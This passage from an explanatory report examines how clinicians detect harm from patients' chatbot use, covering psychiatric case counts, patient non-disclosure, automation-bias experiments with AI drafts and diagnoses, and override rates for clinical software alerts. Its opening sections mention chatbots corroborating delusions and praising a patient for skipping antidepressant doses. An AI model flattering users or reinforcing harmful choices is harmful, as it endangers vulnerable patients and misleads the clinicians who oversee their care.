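The count can also overstate harm. The raters relied on staff notes about the patients, and Petrova points out that the patients' conditions might have worsened without a chatbot. Someone who is becoming manic may write to a chatbot all night because of the mania. Østergaard, who led the study, also had an expectation to confirm. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, he hypothesized in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. That is a reason to have raters from outside the team repeat the exercise, though it doesn't discredit the 38 cases.

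Mentions of potentially harmful use increased over the study period. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. As a hypothetical example, if chatbots harmed 200 of the service's patients every year, and staff recorded 2% of the cases in the first year and 10% in the third, the count would rise from 4 to 20 with no change in harm. Some of the actual increase must reflect wider use, since ChatGPT did not exist when the study period began. The records don't show how much each cause contributed. Østergaard believes we are "only seeing the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible given how many cases the method would miss, but the notes can't be used to estimate that number.

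### What stays hidden

Patients who tell a clinician about their chatbot may differ from those who don't. In the Polish survey, 235 people had not skipped a visit because of AI but had not told a physician about using it. Their most frequent reasons for not telling were fear of a negative reaction from the physician (86.4%) and reluctance to undermine the physician's authority (74.9%). Both reasons are stronger when the chatbot has contradicted the doctor, so disagreements about treatment may be less likely than average to reach the doctor. Comfort with the chatbot may also matter. Balick reports that 47% of the clients who used AI found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, and 13% found it harder.

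Some patients volunteer a good deal about their chatbot use. WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings* (2026) describes a woman in Massachusetts who asked the chatbot Claude to summarize their chats since her last therapy appointment, to help her remember what to bring up. Her therapist will learn more this way than if she said nothing, but the summary comes from the same software whose replies might need checking, and it can easily list what she talked about without including how the chatbot answered.

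A patient who selects excerpts will tend to bring those that seem helpful or flattering. These can still reveal a problem. The woman on sertraline might proudly show her psychologist the message that praised her for listening to her body, because she sees it as support. But she would probably leave out the week of complaints and reassurances before it, and without that context the psychologist may take the message for a single clumsy reply. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that in some reported cases of psychosis, patients disclosed that they used a chatbot but not what they had told it. Complete logs, which some supervised products provide, would prevent this kind of selection.

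Clinician review does not reach people who have no clinician. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* cites a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which nearly 60% of the adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI tools this way. Psychologists' reports and psychiatric records leave these people out. This group may include many people with mild problems who need no care, and some with severe problems who cannot get it.

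### Whether asking would help

The obvious remedy is for clinicians to ask patients about their chatbot use, as McBain and colleagues and Østergaard recommend. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests making this part of the psychosocial history, asking which models patients use, how often, for what purpose, and how this affects their work and relationships. The answers could help a clinician spot symptoms and chatbot replies that reinforce each other.

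No one appears to have tested whether routine questions increase disclosure. If patients mostly stay silent because the subject doesn't occur to them, a simple question would be enough for many of them. Sentio, which trains marriage and family therapists, reports that not thinking to mention it is a more common reason than shame. The Polish answers suggest fear instead, and a frightened patient may answer no, especially if the question sounds like an accusation. The reasons could well differ between a therapist's office and a physician's, and neither source shows which reason is more common among patients as a whole.

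A trial would not be difficult to design. Clinics could add the question to their routine at random, and researchers could compare what patients tell their clinician with what they report in an anonymous questionnaire. The trial should also record what the clinician learns, because an honest answer can still be useless. The woman on sertraline could reply that she chats with an AI most evenings to unwind, and her psychologist would still not know that it had discussed her tablets. Asking whether the chatbot has ever discussed her medication would be more likely to reveal this, provided she remembers the remark and thinks it worth repeating.

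## Experiments on clinicians who check AI output

Even if the woman on sertraline answers her psychologist's question fully and hands over her transcripts, the psychologist still has to notice the praise for skipped doses. Experiments on physicians who check AI output give some idea of how often a reader would notice it, although the material was shorter and simpler than a patient's chats.

Psychologists studied the underlying problem long before AI. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and press a key when it made a rare double jump. After the first half-hour of a two-hour test, they missed noticeably more jumps. Psychologists call this decline in attention a vigilance decrement.

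People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked participants to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Those who had learned to expect no tool stopped searching sooner. A clinician who reads chatbot conversations has both problems, because the reading is long and most of it is harmless.

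### Why people accept what a machine proposes

Automation bias adds to these problems, because the clinician has a ready-made answer to accept. An AI draft saves a physician the effort of composing a reply, but checking it properly also takes effort, and how much depends on the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, while a physician checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose has to repeat much of the reasoning that the AI was supposed to save. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis about why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis.

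Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They concluded that physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

As clinicians come to trust a system whose earlier outputs were correct, each new check seems less worthwhile. Suppose a careful check takes two minutes and catches every error. Finding one error then takes an average of ten minutes if one draft in five contains an error, but almost 17 hours if one in 500 does. A physician who starts skimming in the second case is responding sensibly to experience, but skimming lets dangerous errors through as well as trivial ones.

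People defer to other people in much the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A colleague's note that a transcript raised no concerns may therefore bias a second reviewer who sees it.

These mechanisms can produce errors of omission as well as commission. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI support to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the result suggests that when software flags conversations for review, clinic staff may read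 the unflagged ones less carefully than they would without the software.

### The mammography experiment

The best-known measurement of errors of commission is from 2023, and concerned images. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

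| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez warns against applying these percentages to routine screening, where AI errs much less often and readings affect patients. Still, the experiment shows that people skilled at a task can be misled by seeing a wrong answer first.

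### Errors in drafted messages to patients

A 2025 simulation comes closer to chatbot supervision, because physicians had to judge text that an AI had written for a patient. Many health systems let patients write to their doctor through a website or app called a patient portal, and some now have AI draft the replies. Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check such drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine. Twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending".

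Four of the drafts contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medication and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered generic advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

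In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. A reader's chance of recognising a failure was therefore about one in three, close to the 30% in the sampling example. This estimate is rough, because if seven of 20 physicians correct a draft, the true rate for such physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%.

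Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A clinic that uses edits as evidence of careful review would therefore credit some physicians who improved the wording of a dangerous message but missed the error.

The physicians did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, although 95% had sent at least one message with an error. The researchers suggest that a run of good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. That is plausible, but every physician in the simulation saw drafts, so nobody knows how many would have overlooked the blood clot or the ketoacidosis without them. Some of the misses may reflect haste or gaps in knowledge unrelated to AI.

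Clinic records suggest that physicians are less willing to send drafts than the simulation implies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies. In live pilots, clinicians used about 12% to 20% of the drafts, and 36% in one later follow-up that also included nurses. In that same project, they used 2.6% of drafts with minimal edits or none. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate, 19.4%, in the logs of 75 health professionals in New York.

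Clinicians may leave a draft unused for reasons other than errors. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues describe, some disliked the tone or found the content irrelevant. Low use protected patients from faulty drafts, but use was low partly because the drafts, mostly from GPT-4, were often unhelpful. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the AI. As drafts improve, clinicians will presumably send more of them, so disuse will protect patients less.

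### Physicians trained to question AI

Training is an obvious response to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of instruction in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave each physician 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. Half the physicians received unaltered, error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

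Three physicians who did not know which group they were marking scored the participants' diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% for participants given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

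These averages cover all six cases, including three for which both groups received sound recommendations. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The errors could not have affected physicians who never opened the recommendations, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

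The trial does not establish how much of that loss was automation bias. The comparison group had correct answers available for all six cases, while the other group had them for only three, so some of the gap may come from missing help rather than from being misled. An arm without AI would have separated the two. In a US trial that Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' diagnostic scores by only two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), although the model alone scored far higher than they did. This hints that correct advice adds little, in which case most of the loss in Pakistan came from believing wrong advice. But the American physicians had to write their own prompts, so the two trials are only loosely comparable.

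Sánchez also points out that every participant in Pakistan had received the training. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but it cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. A clinic should therefore not assume that an AI literacy course will make its staff reliable reviewers, though the course may still help.

### Cues that direct a reviewer's attention

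Another approach is to tell physicians which outputs deserve suspicion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomized trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for all participants. Half the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

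The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to substantial. This gain cannot be treated as recovering half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the second trial had no error-free group and used a different model. The physicians received both cues together, so the effect of the general accuracy figure cannot be separated from that of the warning about the particular case.

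The deliberate errors may also have made the cues look better than they would be in practice. When a researcher replaces a model's correct answer with a wrong one, other models have no particular reason to make the same error. A model's own errors often arise from hard or ambiguous cases, where three other models may make the same mistake and trigger a green light. If physicians respond to a green light as the mammogram readers apparently responded to a missing prompt, they will check less carefully than they would have without the cue.

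Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, develop this concern into a general rule: a second checker helps only if it fails on different cases from the first. They cite a classic software experiment in which independently written versions of the same program failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical hospital where clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in

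0.095 × 0.075 ≈ 0.71%

of cases. If an audit finds both wrong in 1.5%, then clinicians also fail on a fifth of the cases that the model gets wrong, about twice what independence predicts. The same applies to having two clinicians read each transcript. Two readers who each catch a third of the failures would together catch 56% if their misses were independent (1 − (2/3)²), and fewer if both overlook the same subtle ones.

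Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's answer, and that reviewers select cases by specific triggers, such as an unsupported citation or a rare presentation, rather than review a fixed share of all cases. Nobody has tested the whole scheme. The first part has some support from a trial they cite, in which the order of answers also influenced the AI. In 58 sampled cases, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. However, they also cite a trial in which teaching medical students to stop and reconsider did not reduce diagnostic errors. A psychologist could cover a chatbot's reply, decide what a good answer would be, and then compare the two, but few would have the patience to do this for seven hours of conversation.

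The form of an AI's explanation may also matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists made 2,020 assessments of real cases. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Written-out reasoning gives a reader more to check. But Sánchez warns that an explanation generated after the fact may not reflect how the system reached its answer, and may increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot's reply to a patient usually contains only advice or reassurance, without any clinical reasoning.

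### When a physician must approve the advice

In all these experiments, physicians received advice or drafts and decided what to do. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's research chatbot for medical diagnosis, AMIE, with added guardrails. The system separates the conversation from the advice, and a physician must approve any advice before the patient receives it.

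The chatbot first takes a broad medical history. It then forms a provisional list of diagnoses, asks questions to tell them apart, and finally summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. A second AI component checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites it, up to three times, if it contains a diagnosis or a recommendation meant for that individual. After the interview, a third component writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The physician sees the transcript, note and draft side by side, and can edit and send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

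In this arrangement, the physician reviews the advice before the patient receives it, but sees the interview only after the patient has read every reply. If the second component works, those replies contain little that could do medical harm, though they could still upset the patient or offer false reassurance.

The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same ban on advice. Then 20 more experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. The researchers told these reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the outcome.

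Raters judged that g-AMIE withheld individual advice in 90% of its interviews, and found no interview where it definitely gave any. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios by an automated rating, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. The reviewing physicians approved 93.3% of its draft messages, with or without edits, and needed about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study spent on full text consultations.

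A high approval rate can mean the drafts were good or the reviewers were lenient. Independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision right in only half of the g-AMIE cases. They thought the message to the patient needed different editing in 43.3% of cases, and that there was too little information in 6.7%. The reviewers' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. When humans had done the interviews, the reviewers' edits tended to improve the diagnosis.

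Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations. A strong draft leaves more room for an edit to make it worse, so some decline could be regression towards the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The reviewers had no training in the task and could not contact the patient directly. They also made changes that barely affect a diagnostic score, such as consistently correcting invented details and often adding advice to seek more urgent care. One g-AMIE note did not account for pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, which could be a serious error.

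Mandatory approval could therefore prevent a few dangerous messages without improving the average one. Sixty scenarios are too few to detect that benefit. If an unsupervised system produced no dangerous messages in 60 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three. The researchers also did not plant errors in the drafts, so the results do not directly estimate how many serious mistakes the reviewers would have caught. Google employees ran most of the study, with actors as patients, and researchers tested AMIE with real patients only later.

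### Evidence that clinicians resist bad advice

Some experiments give a more favourable picture of clinicians. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose treatments in difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI's advice was often poor. Its single recommendation matched the treatment that five experts judged best in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

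Many of these physicians kept part of a poor recommendation and changed the rest, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and altering the drugs that raise blood pressure. Some wrote that disagreeing with the AI made them reconsider the patient. They still relied on it too much in one respect. Seeing a recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that plan by 18.8 percentage points, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

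The way physicians had to respond may explain much of the contrast with the portal messages. In the sepsis experiment, physicians had to choose a treatment from a list of 14 to 16 options, so each made their own decision. In the portal simulation, they were given a complete message that they could send unchanged. Reading a transcript resembles the portal task, because a reviewer who forms no opinion leaves the same record as one who reads carefully and finds no problems.

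The largest trial on this question took place in two busy hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used PreA alone than for those who had not used it.

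To look for copying, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the specialists' notes on PreA patients from their notes on other patients. It performed close to chance, with an F1 score of 0.57 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of target cases a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right). The notes also did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the AI's assessments.

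That conclusion is too strong for what the trial measured. The team showed each report on the patient's phone to prevent physicians from copying it into their notes, and physicians looked at it for an average of 15 seconds. About a quarter to a third of the notes were blank in the sections the researchers compared with PreA's reports. Completed sections disagreed with the reports in only 2.8% to 5.7% of all cases. If PreA usually suggests what the specialist would have concluded anyway, the notes will look the same whether the specialist thinks independently or defers completely.

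The physicians' answers also suggest that PreA influenced them somewhat. Of the 111 physicians, 72 found it useful for their decisions, and 63 of those valued its preliminary diagnoses. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's report does not always visibly change the notes of physicians who then examine the patient themselves. It cannot show whether they would have caught a wrong diagnosis, because the researchers planted no errors and did not measure how often physicians repeated PreA's errors.

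Breast screening provides stronger evidence that people and AI can work well together when the target is rare. In MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but it helped them find more than they missed this way. This supports using software to direct a clinician's attention if researchers have shown, as they did in MASAI, that the combination finds more than people find alone.

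### What carries over to chatbot supervision

The most obvious difference between these experiments and practice is that errors were more common in the experiments. They affected 22% of the portal drafts, 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten, and half of the ChatGPT recommendations. Hu and colleagues cite a simulation in which about 7% of AI replies to hypothetical cancer patients risked severe harm, and the rate for a current model answering everyday questions is probably far lower. When errors are rarer, reviewers have more reason to trust the AI and less practice at finding its mistakes, so the experiments probably overstate the share of errors that clinicians would catch in practice.

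These experiments also overstate how many faulty messages reach patients. When 22% of drafts contain errors and physicians miss two-thirds of them, about 15 faulty messages per 100 get through. If only one message in 500 were faulty in practice, fewer than two per 1,000 would get through even if reviewers missed nine-tenths of them. That low rate would come mostly from the model's accuracy and very little from review, so a clinic with few incidents can't credit its reviewers without checking how many errors there were to find.

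The setting of an experiment can bias the result in either direction. Participants know that researchers will examine their work, which tends to make them careful, and the trial in Pakistan allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. A psychologist who reads transcripts after a full day of patients has less incentive to be careful and less time. However, participants' carelessness harms no real patient, and a participant who suspects a problem cannot contact the patient or draw on past knowledge of her. Which influences are stronger depends on the clinic. The experiments probably overstate how well clinicians perform where review is rushed, and may understate it where a psychologist knows the patient well.

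## What alerts in clinical software show about ignored warnings

A psychologist who cannot read seven hours of conversation a fortnight might have software read it and raise an alert when something looks wrong. Hospitals and clinics have used alerts for decades, mostly to catch dangerous prescriptions. In most studies of these alerts, clinicians dismiss more than they accept.

### How an alert reaches a clinician

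Clinical decision support is software that compares a clinician's actions with the patient's record. When a doctor orders a drug, the program checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if a rule matches. A passive alert is an icon or a line of text that the doctor may never look at, while an interruptive alert opens a window that the doctor must respond to before continuing.

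*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that appeared when a primary care doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. It proposed a drug and a blood test, with both boxes already ticked. If the doctor accepted, the orders went into a basket to be signed or cancelled. The doctor could also defer the alert to the next visit, or override it by choosing a reason such as "will discuss with patient".

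Some systems are stricter about more dangerous drug combinations. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software sorted drug interactions into three levels. For a life-threatening combination, the doctor had to discontinue one of the drugs before going on. For a combination likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could override the alert but had to select a reason. Less serious interactions produced only a passive notice. Only the middle level had a measurable override rate, which is the share of alerts that a clinician dismisses without doing what the alert suggests.

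### Where the 90% figure comes from

Articles on alert fatigue often say that clinicians override more than 90% of alerts. In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma write that override rates for drug-interaction alerts consistently exceed 90%. One early source for such figures is *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003), which covered 3,481 consecutive alerts at five adult practices. Physicians overrode 91.2% of drug-allergy alerts and 89.4% of alerts about high-severity interactions. The study concluded that the software's threshold for alerting was too low.

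A much larger study, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009), analysed 233,537 alerts shown to 2,872 clinicians in three US states. The clinicians accepted 9.2% of interaction alerts, which fits the 90% figure, but they accepted 23% of allergy alerts. Another popular statistic, that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts, appeared in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers. Authors still quote that range, but they usually omit the review's remark that overriding may often be justified.

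Newer reviews report different average override rates. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an average of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) included 44 studies and found an average of 79.8%, with individual rates from 55.4% to 95.7%. In the 2024 review, almost all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so its average is not a reliable estimate for any particular clinic.

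Studies of individual systems are more informative. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a Saudi hospital. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined one in Alabama. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) studied painkiller alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs.

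| Source | Setting and period | Alerts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | 36 US primary care practices, 2009–2011 | 24,849 on drug interactions | 60.2% |
| Alanazi and colleagues | Saudi hospital inpatients, 2020 | 7,098 on drug interactions | 92.2% |
| Massmann and colleagues | US health system, 2020–2024 | 2,361 on genes and painkillers | 37.4% |
| Samal and colleagues | 15 US primary care clinics, 2021–2022 | 1,243 on blood pressure in kidney disease | 59.6% |
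| Masud and colleagues | US hospital, 2023 | 101,492 on drug allergies | 98.9% |

Override rates have not consistently fallen as software has improved. The highest rate in the table is from 2023, and *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that providers overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts that same year. The lower rates come from narrower or better-maintained alerts. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied had spent years removing false positives, and the genetic alerts appeared only for patients with a relevant test result. A clinic can therefore achieve rates of 40% to 60%, but it can't assume it will just because its software is new.

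### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and closed it unread, and one compared the work to "whack-a-mole". Making a mistake could prompt a doctor to start reading alerts again, but the habit of ignoring them tended to return.

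Clinicians ignore alerts partly because there are so many. The Alabama hospital's software produced an average of 11 allergy alerts for each patient who had any. Many alerts also concerned a decision that someone had already made. In the 2003 study, the odds that a physician would override an alert were almost 18 times higher for a renewal than for a new prescription. Massmann and colleagues found that clinicians accepted 96.1% of alerts when the patient had never had a prescription for these painkillers, but 25.1% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old.

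Low relevance gives clinicians another reason to stop reading alerts. Only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts concerned the exact drug the patient was listed as allergic to. The rest concerned related drugs, and the recorded reaction was often nausea or itching. Timing matters too, as the blood pressure alert showed. It opened with the patient's chart, before the doctor had greeted the patient, and one doctor asked in capital letters for it to be eliminated.

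Habit is harder to demonstrate, because a clinician who dismisses an alert quickly may still have judged it soundly. In the Alabama data, clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Clinicians who weighed each alert would presumably have been more cautious with the second group. They overrode 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Masud and colleagues mention automatic dismissal as one explanation, and physicians there told them informally that they expected false alerts and picked a meaningless reason for overriding them.

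### When an override is the right decision

Suppose two doctors each receive 100 alerts, ten of which concern a real danger. The first acts on those ten and overrides the other 90. The second acts on ten harmless alerts and overrides the rest, including all ten that concern a real danger. Both override 90% of their alerts, so the override rate cannot show which doctor has alert fatigue or is harming patients.

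Researchers have to examine patients' records to tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Allergy overrides were usually judged appropriate, while the share for drug interaction overrides ranged from 0% to 95%.

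Slight and colleagues sampled 496 alert overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Reviewers considered 68.2% appropriate. The others included drug combinations that could cause seizures, dangerous heart rhythms or serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction to too much serotonin activity. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed monitoring in only 35.5% of these cases. A supervisor who selects "will discuss at next appointment" after a chatbot alert may be just as likely to forget.

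There is little evidence on actual injuries. Poly and colleagues list the 2003 study among those in which inappropriate overrides increased adverse drug events, but that study reported three events among patients whose physicians overrode an alert and none among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of their 44 studies measured clinical outcomes. Melissa Baysari, who researches alerts at the University of Sydney, says in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that there is limited evidence that alerts change practice or improve outcomes, particularly in hospitals.

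A dismissed alert can still influence care. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the blood pressure alerts and deferred another 14.6%. Yet in the randomized trial, patients whose doctors saw the alerts were more likely to receive a recommended action (49.9% against 34.6%), and their blood pressure improved more. Some doctors apparently closed the alert and ordered the treatment later. In a survey by Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (2009), 63% of clinicians said that in the previous month an alert had led them to do something other than change the prescription.

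Accepting an alert can also be a mistake. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor appeared to have ordered a drug accidentally through the alert. One patient noticed an unfamiliar blood pressure drug on her medication list and wrote to ask about it.

### Repairing the alerts

Sorting alerts by severity, known as tiering, achieves little if it only adds a label. In the 2009 study, clinicians accepted 10.4% of high-severity interaction alerts and 7.1% of low-severity ones. Within the high-severity group, acceptance ranged from 2.2% to 43.1% depending on the drugs involved, which suggests that clinicians knew or cared more about particular combinations than about the label. Tiering can help more when it also determines which alerts interrupt clinicians, as in the Harvard-affiliated practices, where alerts for minor interactions did not.

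Another remedy is to retire alerts that seldom lead to action. A few rules often produce most of the alerts. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, one pair of blood thinners accounted for almost half of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because those patients had already received the drug.

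Turning off alerts also carries risk, since a patient who has received a drug may not have tolerated it. Van der Sijs, in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that turning off interaction alerts throughout a hospital was problematic because physicians' knowledge varied and some departments monitored patients more routinely than others. A warning that is unnecessary on a ward with daily blood tests may be essential on a ward that tests less often.

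Some alerts have faults that people notice only when they look at override totals. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic over six months of 2023, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025). Eleven of the surveyed alerts produced nearly half of all overrides.

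One of the eleven alerts was meant to help nurses arrange a suicide assessment. It appeared more than 141,000 times, and staff took no action 98% of the time. The expert panel blamed the design. A diagnosis such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list could trigger the alert, even if the patient had come in for something else, and the window offered no way to act. A chatbot alert that reacts to the word "depression" would have the same fault in a clinic where most patients are depressed.

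A rule can also start to misfire without any change to its code. Overrides of a Mayo alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking. An expert panel that met regularly did not recognise the alert, so the team had to interview the staff who used it. Chatbot alerts will need similar checks whenever the model or the patients change.

A second person can review the alerts that clinicians override. In the hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, or about 25 changed prescriptions per 1,000 reviews. This kind of review can catch some ignored warnings, but not problems the software didn't flag.

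### A sepsis model that interrupted often and missed most cases

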